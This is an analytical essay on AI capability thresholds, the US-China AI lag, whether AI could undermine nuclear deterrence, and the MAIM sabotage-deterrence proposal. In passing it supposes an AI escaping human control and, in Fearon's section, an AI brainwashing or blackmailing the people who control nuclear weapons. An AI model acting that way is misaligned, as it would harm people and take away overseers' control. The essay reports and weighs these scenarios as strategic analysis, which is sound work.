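This rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those it doesn't know, so a model with a high rate can still make few errors. Suppose one model knows 95 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on three of the other five. Its rate is 60 per cent, but it makes only three errors. A model that knows 50 answers and guesses wrongly on five of the other 50 has a rate of 10 per cent and makes five errors. The rate indicates how far to trust a model not to guess when it doesn't know the answer, which matters a good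 deal to an intelligence analyst, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

Current AI systems have uneven abilities, so whether AGI has arrived depends on which tasks a definition includes. Judging by Epoch's results, released models don't yet meet Brundage's standard for computer work.

The threshold would be even harder to identify in a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but their members can't do alone, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They think patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. If it emerged suddenly, the group's abilities could jump without there being a new model for inspectors to test.

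A developer may also see a jump in capability that nobody outside the company can. The world learned of OpenAI's new model because the company announced it, whereas the first Soviet bomb test left radioactive traces in the air that other countries could detect.

### Two companies, one country

No company has kept a clear lead for long in recent years. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. Companies now sometimes reach the same result at almost the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

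Results like these are not fully independent. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and later learned that the rumours concerned work by an Anthropic employee and a professor at New York University. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it was released, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models. The rumours alone were enough to start the project, so a lead may be hard to keep if rivals can learn that something is possible and then look for their own way to do it.

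On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both now intend to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

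Days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

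Neither company was the only one with this ability, but the United States might have been the only state with it. Both companies are American and both went to Washington first, so the near-ties between them are weak evidence that other states had it too. The near-ties do suggest that any lab with equally good models could find the same weaknesses, so the gap between American and Chinese models matters.

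### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, has since tested two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. Other measurements, such as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover only cyber skills and compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models in these two studies are Chinese.

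| Source | Chinese models | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months (similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
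| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The latest measurement, of cyber skills, shows a gap of six to seven months, and CAISI's figures for general ability are similar. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months.

Chinese models may be further behind than some tests suggest. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, from before GLM-5.2 came out. It found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the published tests, perhaps unintentionally.

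Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September, because American companies had released better models in between.

Measuring a lag in months can obscure a large difference in what the models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the best American models on 41 software flaws. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choosing on the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had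 no active defenders.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If Chinese labs are six to nine months behind, they might be able to find the cryptographic weaknesses about when OpenAI and Anthropic finish changing their own systems. The Chinese labs might do it sooner, because the two companies made their discoveries some time before announcing them.

### Secret models, theft and cost

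All these comparisons use models that companies have released or made available to testers. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one the following January and releases it at once. The releases are six months apart, but the American company finished its model a year earlier. If Chinese companies also hold back their best models, the true gap could be shorter than this example suggests.

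Keeping a model secret gives its owner sole possession only if nobody steals it. Security at OpenAI and Anthropic is around the third of five levels on a RAND scale, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek news site Newsit in *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). That is enough to withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own on its answers. American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had done this to advanced US models, according to The Korea Times.

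Falling costs also erode a lead. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

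OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes proof in the millions of dollars. If it cost $5 million and the price fell at that rate, the same work would cost about $385,000 after a year and $30,000 after two. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from five sets of test questions, not from research. Costs also fall more slowly the longer models have had an ability. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that costs fall by an average of 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. The first rate would cut a price about 75-fold in a year, and the second less than fivefold.

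Falling AI costs help the leader as well as its rivals. A rival that matches last year's best model can run it for much less than it cost originally, but the leader can also run many more copies for the same money, if it has the chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A Chinese lab could therefore have a model as good as the one that solved Navier–Stokes and still find it harder than the leader would to run 10,000 copies at once.

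## Whether advanced AI could upset the nuclear and military balance

A lead of a few months in AI, or a larger stock of chips, would matter most to nuclear-armed states if it let one of them attack another without fear of retaliation. While that fear lasts, it limits what even a much stronger state can do. James Fearon's 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which size and strength decide. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid one that is far richer.

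Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there are broadly three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability, and that AI might help with all of them. A state could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or it could build defences that stop whatever the rival launches.

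### Finding submarines

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for them instead. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sources such as sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites, along with laser satellites that could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would reveal positions only from time to time, so continuous tracking would require underwater drones.

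The attacker would need to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can jam the sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home in guarded waters, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

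From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but Winter-Levy doesn't think the United States could ever have carried out a splendid first strike.

### A century of sensing in ten years

A navy that designs a submarine today has to guess how well its enemies will be able to hear it decades from now. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, sensing would have made a century of progress at the old rate and reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.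 Sensing would already be 50 years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life, a gap that implies a planned retirement in about 2080.

The tenfold speedup is a supposition, not a forecast, but the problem doesn't depend on its being that large. If AI only tripled the pace of progress from 2030, the sensing expected in 2080 would arrive by about 2047, early in the last submarine's service life.

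The example covers only detection, but AI could also help submarines hide by speeding up work on quieter engines and better decoys. A laboratory discovery also wouldn't help find submarines until someone built the sensors and deployed them at sea. Pruet and colleagues mention one possible advance, superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors more practical. When they wrote, AI was beginning to show promise in the search for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

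### Hunting mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud cover. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and pictures of the trucks are easy to find because China parades them through Beijing.

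An attacker can target a truck without knowing its exact position by bombarding the whole area where it might be. Suppose a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the attacker last saw it 30 minutes before the warheads arrive. By then, it could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI tracked the truck until five minutes before impact and sent its position to the warheads in flight, the area would shrink to about 80 square kilometres.

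The defender could win back some of that advantage by making the trucks faster, since doubling their speed would quadruple the area they could be in. It could also hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Much of this is cheap and simple, so a state doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to protect its launchers.

### Cutting off the order to fire

The American nuclear command network includes more than 150 systems, from early-warning satellites to airborne command posts. AI would give an attacker little help against some parts of such a network. A few command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if the attacker knew their location.

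Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to affect the nuclear balance, and also the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might only need to delay the order to retaliate while other weapons destroyed the defender's submarines and launchers. But the attacker would have to get into some of the best-protected networks in the world and stay there unnoticed. A defender that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

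Fearon recommends stricter physical separation of nuclear systems from other networks ("air-gapping") and combining encryption with random codes printed on paper. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found make the paper codes look more worthwhile. If both ends keep a list of random keys secret and use each key only once, even a highly skilled codebreaker has no mathematical pattern to exploit.

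Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that the country's leadership was gone.

### Shooting down the survivors

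A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a defensive system must detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could improve the tracking and help tell real warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn what the decoys look like, and a rival could hide its decoys or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data.

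Winter-Levy estimated that one missile defense system under discussion in the United States would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and asks why a desperate state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear bombs and hide them in an enemy's cities.

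### Why no one could trust the plan

Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. His main reason is that a disarming strike would involve many thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. This has little to do with how intelligent the attacker's AI is, so he applies the conclusion to superintelligence too.

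Suppose an attack has 1,000 essential steps that succeed or fail independently. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole attack works 37 per cent of the time; at 99.99 per cent, it works 90 per cent of the time. A president would need to know which reliability figure was right, but a simulation could only reflect its designers' assumptions. Fearon also draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make so strong a claim.

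Fearon has no answer to one scenario, in which AI can brainwash or blackmail the officers and leaders who control nuclear weapons. He adds that these weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

The argument about testing is strong when applied to a calm government weighing a surprise attack, but weaker in a crisis. A leader who already expects the enemy to strike may accept poor odds, and Fearon himself thinks this kind of mutual fear is more dangerous than a planned attack. Leaders can also misjudge the odds.

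### How many warheads would get through

A simple calculation shows how demanding the task is. Fakti's *Armageddon on Autopilot* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, on course for around 1,500 by 2035. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that every warhead is ready for use and equally likely to survive.

| Share of warheads destroyed | Average number left from 600 | Average number left from 1,500 |
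|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 60 | 150 |
| 99 per cent | 6 | 15 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Even if each warhead has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one of the 600 survives. The average number of survivors is 0.6. In practice many warheads travel together, so the same average could also come from a 0.3 per cent chance that one submarine escapes with 200 warheads, with no survivors otherwise. A government might feel very differently about these two cases.

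A strike combined with missile defences can be much more effective than either alone. If a strike destroys 90 per cent of 600 warheads and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the remaining 60, six get through. Without defences, the strike would have to destroy 99 per cent of the warheads to achieve the same result. A state that expected AI to improve both capabilities would have reason to pursue them together.

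Strategists disagree about whether six would be few enough. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, which most academics in the field favour, an attacker gains nothing worth having if even a small part of the other side's arsenal gets through. The rival damage limitation school, which has long influenced US policy, sees a real difference between losing two cities and losing 20. An AI that raised the success of a first strike from 50 to 90 per cent would therefore matter a great deal to the second school but barely to the first.

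### Whether cheap engineering changes the odds

Pimpale argues more specifically that AI could overturn deterrence. He thinks cost, not physics, has kept a first strike out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always build more than the other side can afford to intercept. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading state might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile. The leading state could then build surveillance satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors at the same time.

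Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would lower the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. At equal prices, a richer country could still win the contest, but the poorer one could get more from its money by adding decoys.

A tenfold cut is itself ambitious. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated these costs entirely, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale expects some savings there, because some expensive components contain only a few thousand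 dollars' worth of parts.

His argument also depends on the lead lasting. If Chinese AI stays six to nine months behind American AI, China would have equally good engineering software long before the United States could finish such a programme. Chinese missiles would then become cheaper too, and the old ratio of ten to one could return. The argument is more convincing if the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement and the gap widens, or if the rival has the software but too few chips to run it on a large scale.

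Goldstein and Salib (2025), in the Lawfare article *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain. They imagine one country setting millions of AI engineers and hackers to work on the problem, and consider Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could find nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he could be right, but note that nuclear weapons rely on old and simple technology, and that nobody can hack a warhead that isn't connected to anything. They think whether deterrence holds matters more than who reaches AGI first, because if it does hold, the winner of the race won't rule the world.

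### One superintelligence or many services

Part of this disagreement comes from different pictures of AI. People who imagine a single superintelligence often assume it would solve every problem at once. If AI is pictured as a set of services, one group of systems improves submarine detection, another works on interceptors and a third looks for software flaws, and each may succeed or fail separately.

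The odds that AI makes a disarming attack possible depend heavily on whether solving one of the problems involved makes solving the others more likely. Suppose such an attack requires a state to find the submarines, find the mobile launchers and stop the surviving missiles, and that AI has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem within ten years. If the three chances are independent, the probability of solving all three is 2.7 per cent. If a superintelligence would solve either all of them or none, the probability is 30 per cent.

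Pruet and colleagues observe that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first state to reach one important threshold might be the first to reach many. They also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in only a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Spiky AI might break into a rival's command network years before it could help find a submarine. That would alarm the rival but would not be enough for a disarming strike.

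AI services may also be available to both sides, so one navy could use them to search the ocean while another uses the same systems to design decoys. Of the four claims in the single-agent picture, Pimpale's scenario requires only near-sole possession, but that must last for years.

A sudden advance in AI would leave rivals less time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. Rivals would see the leading country deploy new satellites and interceptors, and could prepare. They might see nothing if better software started finding mobile launchers in images that country was already collecting. The leading country would still need time to test the software and rewrite its war plans, and its president would have to believe the results.

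### The price of keeping deterrence

States can probably keep their deterrents, but some ways of doing so are dangerous. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears an attack on its leaders may authorize more officers to launch nuclear weapons, and Goldstein and Salib expect that some states might build automatic launch systems like Dead Hand. They also imagine a weak state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by setting off its own stockpile in a remote place, which no missile defence could stop.

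Automated systems could also make aggression easier. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Fakti reports that participants found the threat more convincing, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. The result suggests that a system built to protect a country's deterrent could also help it seize territory, though a survey can't show what a cabinet would do in a real crisis.

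### Wars below the nuclear threshold

AI could change the conventional balance even if the nuclear balance holds. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough, so a country with AGI could win proxy wars against rivals it would not dare to invade. If China reached AGI first, the United States could still deter an attack on its own territory but might no longer be able to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

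Fearon agrees that early users of a military technology can gain an advantage, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, and worries about what better targeting could do in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Once both sides have AI, he guesses that defenders will benefit more, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to sensors and firepower improved by AI. Cyberattacks might also discourage war by making commanders less sure that complicated plans will work. He suspects the largest gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which is close to Drexler's point about implementation capacity.

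### AI already in use

None of these routes to a disarming strike is feasible yet, but some analysts think today's AI is already dangerous. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation in a crisis. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that an algorithm's list of options may leave out the creative ones.

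The armed forces have so far used AI more in conventional war than in nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven is an AI service in Drexler's sense. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision.

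One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Apologies to Caligula*, a Common Dreams opinion column, cites a Bloomberg report that planners had little time to double-check the target list. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

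A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams sharing the checking equally around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target. Even if a human approved every strike, they might not have had time to notice that a building had become a school. Officers responding to a missile warning might have even less time to make a much larger decision.

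## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might try to stop a rival's AI project before it produced anything dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI.

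### The proposal

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state would be alarmed if a rival came close to building superintelligence, because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which could threaten everyone's survival. They expect superpowers to disable such a project rather than wait to see which happens. A state that foresaw this would have little reason to bid for dominance.

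The responses they describe escalate in steps. A state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Hostilities against targets unrelated to AI would be a further step. Starting with the mildest response gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff will emerge by itself but will need maintenance. States would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, watch each other's progress, and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could later supplement spying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

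"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) alongside nonproliferation, which keeps advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which keeps a country from falling behind. These aims are hard to combine. A country has to keep up with its rivals without getting far enough ahead to provoke an attack, and a data centre that a foreign power can easily penetrate may also be easier for criminals to steal from.

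### What the threat assumes about AI

MAIM requires a threshold that rivals can recognise, a project concentrated enough to disrupt, and a lead that would be decisive. Hendrycks puts the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. His example is a fleet of thousands of AIs designing the next generation.

The recursion is also supposed to explain why a short lead could be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted that any country would get far enough ahead, because China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a country that fully automated its AI research could leap ahead. If research went ten times as fast, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

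Fear of domination gives China both a reason and an opportunity for sabotage only if the recursion is neither too fast nor too slow. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a very fast transition would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. If China needs three months to detect a recursion and act, and nine months to catch up, the transition would have to take between three and nine months. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections range from months to years.

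Of the two dangers, domination by one state and loss of control, only loss of control requires an agent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect one state to dominate by using superhuman scientists and engineers, but obedient services like Drexler's could do the same work. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if the AI might escape control, even the leading country's allies would have good reason to worry.

The difference affects what would make a rival feel safe. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap. The theft would make domination less likely, but if the model was prone to escape human control, two countries would now have copies of it.

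### Seeing the line

In a reply soon after the proposal appeared, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point by comparing AI with nuclear missiles. A state can see missiles coming, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none big enough to justify an attack.

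If AI does its share of research almost instantly and people do the rest at their present speed, research goes ten times as fast when AI does 90 per cent of the work, 20 times as fast at 95 per cent and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. The last few percentage points add the most speed, which is a good reason to draw the line at full automation. But a foreign intelligence service would have to tell 95 per cent from 99, and it couldn't do so by counting agents. When OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, its data centres might have looked much the same from outside as if the agents had been designing a new AI.

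AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how deterrence by threat of sabotage could go wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. They might also miss a new design that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. More intensive spying might not help, since an agency that gets close enough to measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's methods and speed up its own country's work.

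Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a devastating enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how devastating it would have to be. Early, mild sabotage can also show a rival that it has gone too far. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. Their cyberattack example is also an easier case than AI development, because a country knows when its power grid has failed but may not know when AI has begun to run a rival's research.

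Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible unless a state can detect violations, and it would need the inspections to detect them. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such a line is easier to monitor and doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence, but it would delay some of AI's benefits.

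### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The RAND critics think the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI projects quite vulnerable, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most labs have lax security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides are partly discussing different targets, since destroying a country's AI industry would take a huge military campaign but interrupting its most advanced project might not.

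A state also has to consider how its rival would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as a success for ambiguous deterrence. If it has kept China from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centres.

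Even a credible threat might not change the leading state's decision. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose a government values success at 100 and stopping at zero, and would lose 5 if its project were sabotaged. It should carry on if its chance of escaping sabotage is more than about 5 per cent. If sabotage led to a wider conflict that raised the loss to 50, it should carry on only if that chance was above 33 per cent. Abecassis similarly concludes that sabotage alone would probably be too weak a deterrent, and that states would have to threaten broader attacks, with a much higher risk of war.

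Mazarr and his colleagues warned that the threat of sabotage could even make the leading state hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent an attack.

Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both projects slowed, but Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage stop a project. A delay might still let a rival that is close behind take the lead. If China is seven months behind and sabotage delays the United States by a year, China ends up five months ahead, provided the United States doesn't do the same to China.

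Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended. This is a weaker claim than saying that the threat would deter every power from trying.

Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming that the United States is in the lead. The estimates are about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent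 chance that China would act and the United States would not back down, which could mean anything from continued research in better-protected data centres to a nuclear war.

### Data centres as exposed bombers

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas deterrence under mutual assured destruction held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by doing so. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research almost to the point of paranoia.

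Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two systems differ. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was meant to prevent a capability from appearing. Since MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, they say, it needs neither a protected second strike nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail is deterred whoever makes it fail. Some of the confusion about retaliation comes from MAIM's supporters. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to make clear that destabilizing projects "will provoke retaliation". The comparison with Iran leaves out the hardest case, a rival that could respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

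A data centre about to produce a decisive weapon is both dangerous and easy to destroy, like the American bombers of the early 1950s. Each side would gain by attacking first and would know that the other would gain too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and that agreed warnings and inspections should reduce the temptation. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage gives each side another reason to hide its work, which makes that work harder for rivals to judge. Whether MAIM reduces the temptation overall depends on whether states would accept the inspections as well as make the threats.

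The word "mutual" also fits some countries better than others. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't compete. Russia would also have little AI of its own to lose to retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Why it could last only some years

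Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a temporary measure to hold off superintelligence for "some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. It becomes harder to maintain over time for several reasons.

The risk of error accumulates over time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month of a false alarm serious enough to cause an attack. The chance of at least one such alarm is then 45 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten.

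AI projects may also become easier to hide. Suppose a dangerous project needs $10 billion worth of chips today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years the chips would cost about $120 million, and many more governments and companies could afford and conceal them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually help to verify what smaller, scattered projects are doing, but Arnold objects that such tools don't yet exist and may not arrive in time.

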